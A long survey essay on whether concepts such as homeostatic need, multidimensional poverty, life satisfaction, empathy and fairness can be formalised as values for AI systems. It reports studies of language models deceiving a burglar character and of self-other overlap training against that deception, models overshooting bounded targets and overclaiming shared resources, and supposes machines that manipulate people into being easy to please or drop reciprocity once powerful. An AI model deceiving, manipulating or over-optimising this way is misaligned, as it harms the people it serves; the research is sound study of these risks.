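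They admit that their account of empathy is oversimplified and that some of it is speculation about hypothetical creatures. Reciprocity may also be less accidental than they suggest, because returning favours can benefit any agents that meet repeatedly and can punish each other. But this offers people little protection, because a machine that had worked out these benefits for itself could stop returning favours once it was powerful enough not to need anyone's help.

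The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect every intelligent machine to come to care about empathy and fairness. It is a much weaker objection to building machines that use these concepts. Human humour may be just as accidental, but a system trained on human writing can still learn a lot about which jokes people find funny. A value that arose by accident is also still a value, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves regard empathy as the foundation of much that is valuable about people.

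### Having a concept and being moved by it

A swindler who preys on lonely people needs to understand loneliness and trust very well. He may recognise them faster than the victim's family does, and he uses this skill to choose his victims. Similarly, two machines could have identical concepts of cruelty, but one could use the concept to avoid cruel plans and the other to find them.

Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be cruel without feeling at least slightly averse to it. Even if they are right, a machine can predict that people will call an act cruel without itself judging the act cruel. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns only whether one agent's concept can be found in another's model, not what either agent wants.

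The designer therefore has to connect the concept to the machine's decisions. One way would be to score each plan by the machine's own concept of fairness and choose the plan with the highest score. But that score is another proxy, so maximising it could lead to plans that no person would call fair. It may be safer to use the concept to reject clearly unfair plans and then choose among the rest by other means. This still relies on the machine recognising unfairness in plans unlike any it has seen.

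### What the proposal has to show

The concepts would have to be precise enough that two teams of programmers, both asked to make a hospital's waiting list fair, would build systems that agree about most patients. People would also have to share the concepts. If fairness means equal shares in one town and shares in proportion to work in another, a designer who specifies "fairness" still has to choose between them. And machines would have to learn how people apply the concepts, since a system could use the word "fair" correctly in conversation and still divide things unfairly.

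Concepts also conflict. Someone whose friend has written a bad poem may have to choose between honesty and tact. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a broader value, such as respect for the listener, that explains when each matters more. This could help if the friend is about to send the poem to a publisher, because respect then seems to favour honesty. If the friend wrote it for a family party, respect may not favour either one. Someone would then have to weigh honesty against tact, which is the same kind of weighing that a utility function requires.

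Finally, the concepts have to work in situations nobody had in mind when they formed. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that landowners owned the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, because otherwise every cross-country flight could lead to countless trespass lawsuits. A list of landowners' earlier preferences wouldn't have suggested this answer, but someone who understood why people value owning land could have seen that a plane far overhead hardly affects them. The landowner in the 1946 case, a chicken farmer, still won compensation, because military planes had flown as low as 83 feet over his farm and frightened many of his birds to death. The court did not say exactly how high his property extended.

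## Can deprivation and satisfaction be measured?

Deprivation and satisfaction are good concepts to test first because researchers have quantified both for decades. Neuroscientists describe hunger and thirst as distances from what the body needs, economists count the basic goods that people lack, and other researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. These measures often agree, but someone can score as badly deprived on one and content on another.

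### Distance from a set point

A body works well only if its temperature, blood sugar and water stay within narrow ranges. Biologists call the process of keeping them there homeostasis, and the ideal level of each quantity its set point. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses set points to define reward. In its model, a body's drive is its distance from its set points, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that drive.

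Suppose an animal needs only food (f) and water (w), and the set point for each is 10. In the simplest version,

drive = √((10 − f)² + (10 − w)²).

An animal with 7 units of food and 6 of water has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal worth 3 units of food brings the drive down to 4.

| Event | Food | Water | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 6 | 5 | |
| First meal | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
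| Then a second meal | 13 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Or a drink instead | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The reward for a meal depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal had not been thirsty, the first meal would have cut the drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit this pattern, including some in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

In their full model, the drive is the m-th root of the sum of the gaps, each raised to the power n. If n is larger than m and both are above 1, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. For example, with n = 4, m = 2 and a single need, the drive is the square of the gap, so closing the gap from 4 to 3 brings a reward of 7, while closing it from 1 to 0 brings a reward of 1. The animal also avoids risk, because a guaranteed gap of 2 means a drive of 4, while a coin toss between gaps of 0 and 4 means an average drive of 8.

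In all versions of the model, the drive can't fall below zero, and anything beyond the set point makes the animal worse off. A machine that fed the animal would therefore have no reason to fill the world with food, or to sacrifice other things to the animal's needs once it had met them. This makes omitting an attribute less dangerous but still not safe. The machine could keep the animal in a cage if the model had no set point for freedom, or hoard huge reserves to make a future shortage slightly less likely.

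If these rewards are simply added up over time, an animal loses nothing by letting a drive grow before satisfying it. An animal that goes straight from a drive of 5 to 0 collects 5. Another that lets its drive rise to 8 before bringing it down to 0 collects −3 + 8, which is also 5, although it came closer to death. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising reward amounts to keeping the body near its set points only if later rewards count for less. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, the first animal still gets 5 but the second gets −3 + 7.2 = 4.2. A designer who used this reward for a machine that looks after patients would also need to discount later rewards, because otherwise the machine would earn no more for preventing a crisis than for letting it happen and undoing it later.

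The animal also has to estimate how much an outcome will help, and its estimate can be wrong. In one experiment, researchers taught thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. They then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in the other. Only the first group took to the yellow key, although both kinds of delivery relieve thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food and drink before digesting them, using taste as a proxy for what they need. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

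Roland Pihlakas, an independent AI safety researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* (2025) that AI systems should treat many human goals this way. He includes social contact as well as temperature and hunger, since people suffer if they are too isolated. People can plausibly have too much company as well. Physiologists can determine which blood sugar levels keep a body working, but nobody has a comparable way to find the right amount of friendship. For some goods, such as justice, having more may never be harmful.

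### Falling below a social minimum

Governments that measure poverty have to choose a minimum that people should not fall below. Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed a way to do this for several goods at once. The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI) now uses their method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. OPHI publishes the index each year with the United Nations Development Programme, and it covers 100 countries in developing regions (OPHI, *Multidimensional Poverty and the AF method*).

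The method uses two kinds of cut-off. Suppose a village of ten people considers clean water, schooling, electricity and food equally important. One cut-off for each good determines who lacks it, such as fewer than six years of school. A further cut-off determines how many goods someone must lack to count as poor. If the village sets this at half, and four people lack 2, 2, 3 and 4 goods, then 40% of the village is poor. These four lack 50%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the goods, an average of 68.75%. The index multiplies the two figures:

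0.4 × 0.6875 = 0.275.

The index equals the 11 goods that poor people lack, divided by the 40 that would be missing if everyone lacked everything. Alkire, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology*, call it the adjusted headcount ratio. If someone who lacks two goods loses a third good, the share of poor people stays at 40%, but the index rises from 0.275 to 0.3.

The index depends only on whether people are above or below each cut-off, so nobody has to decide how much worse two years of schooling is than four. The drawback is that someone with five years of schooling and someone with none affect the index equally. Other measures in the same family count how far people fall below a cut-off, but they require data in which the distances between values are meaningful.

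The results depend heavily on where the village sets the second cut-off. Suppose three of the other six people each lack one good.

| Goods a person must lack to count as poor | Share of people who are poor | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.275 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.175 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.1 |

The weights also affect who counts as poor. If the village gives water a weight of 40% and the other goods 20% each, someone who lacks schooling and electricity has a score of 40%. She no longer counts as poor under the original cut-off of half, although nothing in her life has changed. The village could also have put internet access or safety from violence on the list. Anyone who uses Alkire and Foster's method has to make these decisions themselves and write them down, which lets other people object.

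In a later version of *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster say the index can be interpreted as a measure of unfreedom. They connect this interpretation with Sen's capability approach, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. A woman on a religious fast and a woman in a famine may eat equally little, but only the first could eat if she chose to. To measure unfreedom, the index therefore has to count goods that people cannot get and leave out those they have turned down.

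The index works better as a description of the village than as a target, because a machine that simply minimised it would often help the wrong people. Suppose the machine has two goods to give away. If it gives one to each of the two people who lack two goods, neither counts as poor any longer, and the index falls from 0.275 to 0.175. If it gives both to the person who lacks everything, that person still counts as poor, and the index falls only to 0.225.

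### Asking people how satisfied they are

Survey researchers avoid choosing a list of goods by letting people judge their own lives. The World Values Survey asks how satisfied people are with their life as a whole, while the US General Social Survey asks whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Other surveys ask whether people felt happy during the past week. Psychologists also use the Satisfaction with Life Scale, published in 1985, on which people rate their agreement with each of five statements from 1 to 7, giving a total between 5 and 35.

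People who rate their satisfaction out of 10 can take into account anything that matters to them, but their ratings may show only that one level of satisfaction is higher than another, not by how much. In that case, average ratings mean little. A town where everyone answers 6 has a higher average than one where half answer 3 and half answer 8, but the second town would be more satisfied on average if the difference in satisfaction between a 6 and an 8 were larger than that between a 3 and a 6. We also can't tell from the answers alone whether one person's 8 means the same as another's.

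### Choosing against one's own happiness

Economists sometimes use satisfaction scores in place of utility, on the assumption that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption with 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Participants read about two options. Most said both which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied, but some answered only one of these questions.

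One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 and allowed about 6. In Denver, 87% of people chose the job they thought would make them happier. Another 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% expected to be happier with the money but chose more sleep. If these mismatches were random mistakes, the two groups would be about the same size.

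Across all scenarios, choices matched predicted happiness 83% of the time. Mismatches were most common among students facing decisions like the important ones in their own lives. The table leaves out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Students' choice | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second | Expected to be happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
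| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| An interesting career or a practical one | 35% | 3% |
| A more sociable college or a more selective one | 22% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit as a check, since they expected people to choose whichever they thought they would enjoy more. In all seven scenarios that traded money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Economists who use satisfaction to price things that nobody sells could therefore price them too high. Suppose a quiet street raises satisfaction by 0.2 points and an extra $1,000 a year raises it by 0.1. The quiet then seems to be worth $2,000 a year. If money counts for twice as much in people's choices as in their satisfaction, they would pay only $1,000.

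Some of these choices may be mistakes, but UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists are misinterpreting what people want. Predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain what people chose, even after Benjamin and colleagues accounted for predicted happiness. A student who picks the practical career may therefore be rationally giving up some happiness for control over her life, or she may be overestimating how much status will matter to her. We can't tell which from the survey, and because the choices were hypothetical, she might have chosen differently if the job had been real.

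Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball later tried to measure the other things people care about. In a 2014 paper with Nichole Szembrot, they listed 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. From these choices they estimated the relative weight of each aspect. Aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom had high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction.

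With such weights, researchers could build an index of how someone's life is changing. Suppose family happiness has a weight of 1 and social status a weight of 0.3. If someone's rating of her family's happiness falls by 5 points in a year and her rating of her status rises by 10, her index changes by −5 + 3 = −2. The index is close to a utility function with concepts as inputs, and it has some of the same weaknesses. The weights apply only to small changes, so we can't use them to work out whether any amount of status would make up for losing one's family. If aspects overlap, the index also counts some things twice. And people might give different weights if researchers asked in a different way, as they did with bets.

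### Adapting to deprivation

In Keramati and Gutkin's example, the drive falls to zero if the animal gets enough food and water. It would also fall to zero if the set points dropped to the animal's current levels, 7 and 6. Animals can't choose to lower their set point for blood sugar, but people can do something similar by lowering their hopes.

Sen objected to judging people's lives by their satisfaction or desires, because a deprived person's survey answers may hide how badly off she is. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In that survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier, since they were among the most deprived people in the region.

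Like the music service, a machine that maximised satisfaction would have an incentive to make people easy to please. Persuading a tenant that damp walls are normal might raise her satisfaction score as much as repairing them, at far less cost.

One reply is that adaptation is far from complete. In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, people rated their lives from 0, the worst possible, to 10, the best. National averages ranged from about 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.7 in Finland. If people fully adapted to their circumstances, the averages would be much closer together. Satisfaction scores therefore carry a lot of information about deprivation, though they may understate it.

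Adaptation can also be good. Someone who loses the use of her legs may give up mountaineering, take up music and come to enjoy her life as much as before. It would be insulting to treat her satisfaction as a delusion. The philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote about adaptive preferences in the 1980s, distinguished people who deliberately reshape their desires from people like the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. But both groups can give the same answers to a survey, so a machine would need to know how their desires formed to tell them apart.

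In 2011 the philosopher Serene Khader added that many people who seem to have adapted are making the best of bad options. A woman may let her husband and sons eat first to keep her place in the household, even though she thinks she deserves as much as they do. She still wants more food, and would eat more if she could do so without losing anything else. Outsiders can learn this by asking what she would do if her options were better. If they assume that her preferences are defective, they may take away the arrangement that protects her.

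Sen's response was to measure what people are able to do as well as how they feel. This again requires choosing a list of abilities, a choice he wanted to leave to public discussion. A designer could use both kinds of measure and investigate further when they conflict. If someone lacks clean water, schooling and electricity but rates her life at 9, she may have adapted to hardship, or she may care most about things that aren't on the list. The designer would need another normative assumption to decide between these explanations.

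### Bounded needs in language models

A measure with a natural stopping point is of little use if the machine doesn't stop there. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argued that AI safety tests had neglected bounded needs, and introduced small simulated worlds to examine them. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) then gave language models simpler versions of these worlds, in which the model reads a few numbers and replies with one or two.

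In the simplest test of this kind, the model had to keep one level near a target. At each step the level drifted up or down at random, and the model chose how much to add. It received 1 point for each unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, it also lost 10 points for each unit of the gap. The model saw these two scores separately, along with the history so far. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran the test ten times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. Both models largely succeeded.

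Managing two independent levels was much harder. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second even when it was already too high. By the end, the first level was 5 above its target and the second was 227 above. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts, eventually adding 325 units in a single step to a level already more than 10,000 too high. Under the scoring rule, that step earns about 325 points for consumption and loses about 110,000 for excess.

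The models also did badly when they had to divide 10 units at each step between two stocks, with each extra unit worth less than the last. An even balance was best, but in one run Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a blog post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same tests, reports that an explicit hint to balance the two notably improved performance, though some runs still failed. It also reports that models that went wrong usually didn't recover.

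Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have copied the pattern of their own recent answers instead of responding to the situation, or their training may have rewarded the sum of several scores, in which case pushing one score as high as possible is often good enough. The *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes training systems on target ranges and diminishing returns instead. The tests didn't evaluate this proposal, since the models only read about their rewards and weren't trained on them, but they show that describing a bounded need to a language model doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the bound.

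The evidence is also limited. Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected examples of failure and didn't report how often each kind occurred. Some runs succeeded from start to finish. Both models date from 2024 and were small even by that year's standards, and a February 2026 revision of the paper added no newer ones.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports a related experiment in which AI agents with stated needs drew on a shared resource. When GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the models tested, was told to maximise total welfare and faced no limit on requests, its average overclaim ratio, a measure of how far requests exceeded needs, was 0.64. The ratio fell to 0.07 with a visible limit, and to 0 when the model was also told to request only what it needed. Yet the resource was used most efficiently when requests became more expensive as demand rose, with an efficiency of 0.97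 compared with 0.93 under that instruction. The researchers made these comparisons after the fact, so the findings are better treated as a suggestion for further tests than as a firm result.

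## Can empathy be turned into a rule for weighing other people's interests?

Measures of deprivation and satisfaction describe how each person is doing, but they don't determine how much one person should give up for another. People often decide this by empathy. For example, someone giving a party might turn the music down because she imagines her neighbour lying awake. A designer who wanted a machine to do the same would have to work out what empathy consists of and how much it should count.

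### Understanding, sharing and caring

Psychologists use "empathy" for several abilities. Cognitive empathy is understanding another person's state, affective empathy is sharing it, and empathic concern is caring about it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these depend on different parts of the brain.

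A person can share someone's feeling, understand it, or care about them without doing all three. A baby who cries because other babies are crying shares their distress without understanding it. A poker player can recognize her opponent's fear but not feel it. A surgeon can care about a patient without sharing his pain, which probably helps her operate better.

### A weight on the other person's welfare

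The simplest way to formalise caring is to give the other person's welfare a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − w) × own gain + w × other person's gain.

Suppose the party is worth 4 to the host and costs her neighbour 10 in lost sleep. If w, the weight she gives his interests, is 0.3, the party scores 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so she cancels it. If w is 0.2, it scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so she goes ahead. The formula doesn't determine which weight she should use. At 0 she ignores her neighbour, at 0.5 she counts his interests and her own equally, and at 1 she ignores herself. A negative weight would mean she wanted him to lose sleep.

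The result also depends on how we measure his loss. His unit of utility is arbitrary, and if we double it, his loss from the party falls to 5. With w at 0.3, the party then scores 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, and the host goes ahead.

Albarracin and colleagues apply the same formula to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The table shows how a player with each weight would score a single round.

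| Weight on partner | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

A player with a weight of 0.1 always defects, and one with a weight of 0.5 always cooperates. Oddly, a player with a weight of 0.3 should defect against partners who cooperate and cooperate with partners who defect. This is because the formula includes what the partner receives but not how he has behaved.

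In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, two players kept cooperating when both gave enough weight to each other's interests. When the weights were very unequal, the more caring player was easy to exploit. Some players also learned to predict their partner's moves, but this produced no cooperation when they gave the partner's interests a weight of 0. Planning further ahead helped a lot against a partner who copied the player's last move, but slightly reduced cooperation when the player expected little in return. Albarracin and colleagues chose the weights, so the simulations don't show where caring might come from.

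Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a similar distinction with simulated animals that try to keep their energy near a set point. One animal has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner that can't reach any. The first animal shared only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own, equivalent to a w of one third in the formula above. Seeing that the partner was hungry wasn't enough. With this addition, an animal that couldn't see its partner's state passed food very often, to be safe, while one that could see it learned to pass food when the partner was hungry.

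Animals that cared only about their own energy were almost certain not to pass food, because doing so never benefited them. In a further, more informative experiment, the animals could observe only outward expressions of each other's energy. Each learned to read its partner's expressions from how its own expressions matched its own energy, which relies on the animals having similar bodies.

### Would you rather be Ana or Ben?

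The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to compare one person's units of utility with another's. He imagined a judge with preferences about being different people in different situations. She might prefer being Ben with a day off to being Ana with a week's holiday. Ken Binmore calls these empathetic preferences. They differ from caring about someone, because a person can know whether she would rather be you in your position or herself in hers without wanting to help you.

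Harsanyi assumed that the judge's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that when she imagines being Ana or Ben, she ranks gambles exactly as that person does. Her utility function for being each person must then match that person's own, except for the unit and the zero point. Her preferences between being Ana and being Ben determine how many of Ana's units equal one of Ben's.

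Suppose again that Ana and Ben each give a holiday a utility of 1, a day off 0.3 and nothing 0. The judge thinks it would be equally bad to be either of them with nothing. She is indifferent between being Ana with a holiday and a coin toss between being Ben with a holiday and being Ben with nothing, perhaps because Ben is exhausted and would get much more out of a week away. For her, a unit of Ana's utility is therefore worth half a unit of Ben's. If there is one holiday and one day off to give out, she compares

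Ben gets the holiday: 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15

Ana gets the holiday: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.8

and gives the holiday to Ben.

But another judge may compare them differently. Someone who thinks Ana gets twice as much out of holidays would reverse the two totals and send Ana. Neither judge is wrong about what Ana or Ben prefers.

Harsanyi replied that people's tastes have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and that judges who fully took these causes into account would agree. The philosopher John Broome objected that a cause of a preference is not the same as something we have preferences about. Two judges might know that a strict upbringing makes people love order and still disagree about whether they would rather be someone with that upbringing.

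Binmore thinks people in the same society come to share empathetic preferences through social evolution and bargaining, though he doesn't expect all judges to agree. This might give a designer one set of weights for each society. But people raised in a caste system might agree that a servant's exhaustion counts for little, and their agreement would be a poor reason to build that weighting into a machine.

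### Putting a machine in someone else's place

Designers of machines have mostly asked a simpler question than Harsanyi's, namely how the machine itself would fare in the other person's position. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an early version, based loosely on the golden rule. The system learns how good each situation is for itself. It then estimates how good the situation would be if it swapped places with another agent, and averages the two values using a weight that the designer chooses.

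In one test, a simulated robot shared a room with a cat, and each could harm the other by colliding with it. The robot received a reward only for staying in operation. A purely selfish robot often harmed the cat, which removed the only danger in the room. Robots that gave the cat more weight took longer to learn, but eventually survived without harming it. A robot with an ordinary penalty for harming the cat also harmed it less often, but its designers had to think of that penalty in advance.

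In another test, a robot and a person collected batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever picked it up, and each further one was worth 0.1 less to them. A robot with five batteries would gain only 0.5 from another, while a person with none would gain 1, so a robot that weighed both interests equally had reason to leave some for the person. Equal weights led to the most equal division. When the robot gave the person's interests a weight of 0.75, it ended up with less than the person did.

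This method works if the machine and the other agent want the same things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward from plugging itself into a wall socket, while a cat would not. A robot that applied the golden rule to the cat would make the same mistake as a person who loves surprise parties and throws one for a shy friend. Treating others as they want to be treated could avoid this mistake, but the machine would have to infer what they want from their behaviour, which requires normative assumptions.

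*EMOTE* (2023) tries to correct the mistake by training a system to translate another agent's situation into its own. In one simulated game, each agent collects its own pellets. The system learned to translate the other agent's pellets into its own, and its own pellets into bare floor, since the other agent had no use for them. In a different game, the other agent kept heading for a door with a button in front of it, and the system sometimes mistranslated the button as a pellet, as though the agent wanted the button.

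Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also studied projection, using three games where cooperating means giving up reward. In one, somebody has to clean a river for no reward so that apples will grow for everyone. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then applied those predictions to what the other agents saw and did to estimate how well they were doing. In all three games, the best of these agents produced more in total than agents that considered only themselves, and scored higher on a measure that combines the total with how it was distributed.

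Agents that had to guess the others' rewards sometimes did better than agents that knew them. When the agents disliked inequality, for instance, those that guessed produced more in the river game and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much. In a game about overharvesting, the agents that knew the true rewards got a higher total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

In these main experiments, every agent received the same rewards for the same events, so projection was accurate by design. If the rewards had differed, an agent would have estimated what it would receive in another's place. Mohamed and colleagues also found that they had to add an estimate of others' future rewards to what those agents had earned so far, because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off on past rewards alone, even though it is about to have plenty of apples.

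### Representing oneself and others alike

Some neuroscientists think that people empathise partly by using the same brain activity to represent their own states and other people's. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to produce something similar in language models. They wrote pairs of sentences about someone who wants to steal an object and needs a room recommended. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether that someone was the model or a character called Bob. They then trained each model to have more similar internal activity when processing the two sentences.

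Carauleanu and colleagues tested the models by describing a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. In this scenario, the model and Bob, a burglar, both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. They counted sending him to the wrong room as deception. They also tested the models on a treasure hunt that was less like the training sentences. Before training, all three models had deceived Bob almost every time in the treasure hunt.

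| Model | Deception before training | Deception after training | Deception in treasure hunt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The training slightly lowered the two larger models' scores on a general test of ability. It didn't make the models confuse themselves with Bob, since they could nearly always still say where he believed an object was when they had seen it somewhere else.

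These are large effects for a simple method, but they concern honesty more than empathy. A model that treats Bob like itself will send him to the room it would choose, and this counts as honest because Bob wants the same object. The result doesn't show that the model would give any weight to the interests of someone who wanted something different. The scenarios were also short and artificial, and the smallest model's failure in the treasure hunt suggests that the training doesn't always carry over to new situations.

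Language models seem to represent empathy internally. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) tested whether simple classifiers could use the internal activity of three small models to identify empathic text. The classifiers were nearly perfect, even for a model with no safety training, and removing obvious empathy words from the text made no difference. This suggests the models have learned the concept from ordinary text, but not that they act on it.

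### Does simulating people lead to caring about them?

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Sotala suggests that recognising what other people want may be close to caring about it. People constantly simulate one another to get along. For example, two people carrying a table across a room can work out who should take which end without speaking. Sotala thinks that caring about someone adds one more component to this ability, which makes it rewarding to imagine that person getting what they want. He has no interest in dolls, but he is happy when he pictures a friend who collects them enjoying a new one.

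A machine that follows instructions well has to predict what people want. If Sotala is right, ordinary progress in AI will supply most of what a caring machine needs, and designers will only have to add the last component. This conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that kindness depends on accidents of human evolution. Sotala accepts that evolution shaped when people feel kindness rather than envy or fear, but he thinks the basic motive is simple. He presents this as a hypothesis and adds that such a machine might care about only one person or group.

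Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the same argument would apply to almost anything. A capable machine will also understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", so perhaps designers need only make it value that. The hard part is the extra component, because designers would have to find out which of the machine's thoughts are simulations of other people's wants, and decide how it should treat the wants of someone who is drunk or brainwashed. Sotala replied that simulating others' preferences may have a simpler description than most concepts, and that training might produce it without anyone writing it by hand, as has happened with language. He admitted that he doesn't know what kind of training would do this.

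Another reader pointed out that a weak machine can look kind for several reasons. Once it is powerful enough, a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences over time will make people easier to please, and one that aims to satisfy their current preferences will stop them from ever changing their minds. Sotala agreed that real kindness does neither, but while a machine is weak, its behaviour may not show which motive it has.

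Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, gives a separate argument for optimism. Brains learn to predict which situations will be rewarding, and they represent "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" in similar ways. Some of the good feeling about the first should therefore carry over to the second, even in a creature that evolved to care only about itself.

Byrnes answers that brains are good at learning differences that matter. A child who loves tofu may be pleased when she first sees feta, because they look alike, but after one bite she will form a separate opinion of feta. Likewise, a small child may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get a hug, but she will soon learn that other people's hugs don't feel like anything to her. Byrnes concludes that lasting empathy needs some further mechanism that evolution gave us. If he is right, the effects of Carauleanu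 and colleagues' training might fade once a model received rewards for treating itself and others differently, although their experiments didn't test this.

One of Byrnes's readers describes coming from behind to win a strategy game, imagining his opponent's dismay and chuckling. His simulation of the opponent may be perfectly accurate, but it leads him to act as if the weight w were negative. Simulating someone accurately therefore does not by itself make the weight positive.

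### Empathy and the waiting list

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a bad guide even for people who want to help. He compares it to a spotlight because it favors whoever is nearby, attractive or easy to imagine and neglects everyone else. He recommends compassion, meaning caring about people without sharing their feelings, together with careful reasoning about what would help them.

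One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her ahead of other children, some of whom needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to listen objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

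We can describe this as a change in weights. Suppose that moving Sheri up would benefit her by 4 and harm a sicker child by 10. If both children count equally, the total is −6. If imagining Sheri's feelings triples her weight, the total becomes 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. Nobody had interviewed the other child, so her feelings didn't change the result. Donors may make a similar mistake, and *Not just for therapy chatbots* cites evidence that emotion can lead people to choose more personally compelling but less effective charities.

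Bloom's critics reply that people have some control over whom they empathize with. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that empathy is partly a choice, and that people often avoid it when it would burden them. In a 2011 study by Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne, people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one only when they expected to be asked for money. This suggests that they were holding their feelings back, perhaps to protect themselves. Batson's participants might also have chosen differently if they had heard from every child on the list, though nobody can listen to a thousand interviews before each decision.

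Another reply is that reasoning about whom to help is useless to someone who doesn't care about anyone. Bloom can accept this, since he wants people to feel compassion, but most people may not be able to become compassionate without first sharing others' feelings. Simulated agents can evidently treat others well without sharing their feelings. The robot that spared the cat felt nothing, as far as anyone knows, and Albarracin and colleagues' simulated players cooperated because of a number in a formula.

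Partiality also isn't always a mistake. Most people think a father should care more about his own daughter than about a stranger's, and a machine that helps him plan her birthday should probably do the same. A machine that manages a hospital's waiting list, though, should be impartial. Its designers could give every child the same weight, however much the machine knows about each one. But if they trained it on the choices of people who had just imagined how Sheri felt, it would learn to move her up the list.

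## Can fairness and reciprocity be written as formulas?

A fixed weight on another person's welfare, like the one the party host gave her neighbour, does not depend on whether he is already better off than she is or on how he has treated her. Economists have tried to build both considerations into the utility function. A formula for inequality aversion uses only what each person ends up with, while one for reciprocity also requires information about what each person could have done instead.

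### Being behind and being ahead

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed the best-known formula for inequality aversion. For two people it is

value = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead).

A person can't be both behind and ahead of the other, so at least one of the last two terms is always zero. Alpha is how much a person minds having less than the other, and beta is how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that alpha is at least as large as beta and that beta is below 1, since someone with a higher beta would throw away her own money to reduce her lead. In larger groups, the formula averages the gaps between the person and everyone else.

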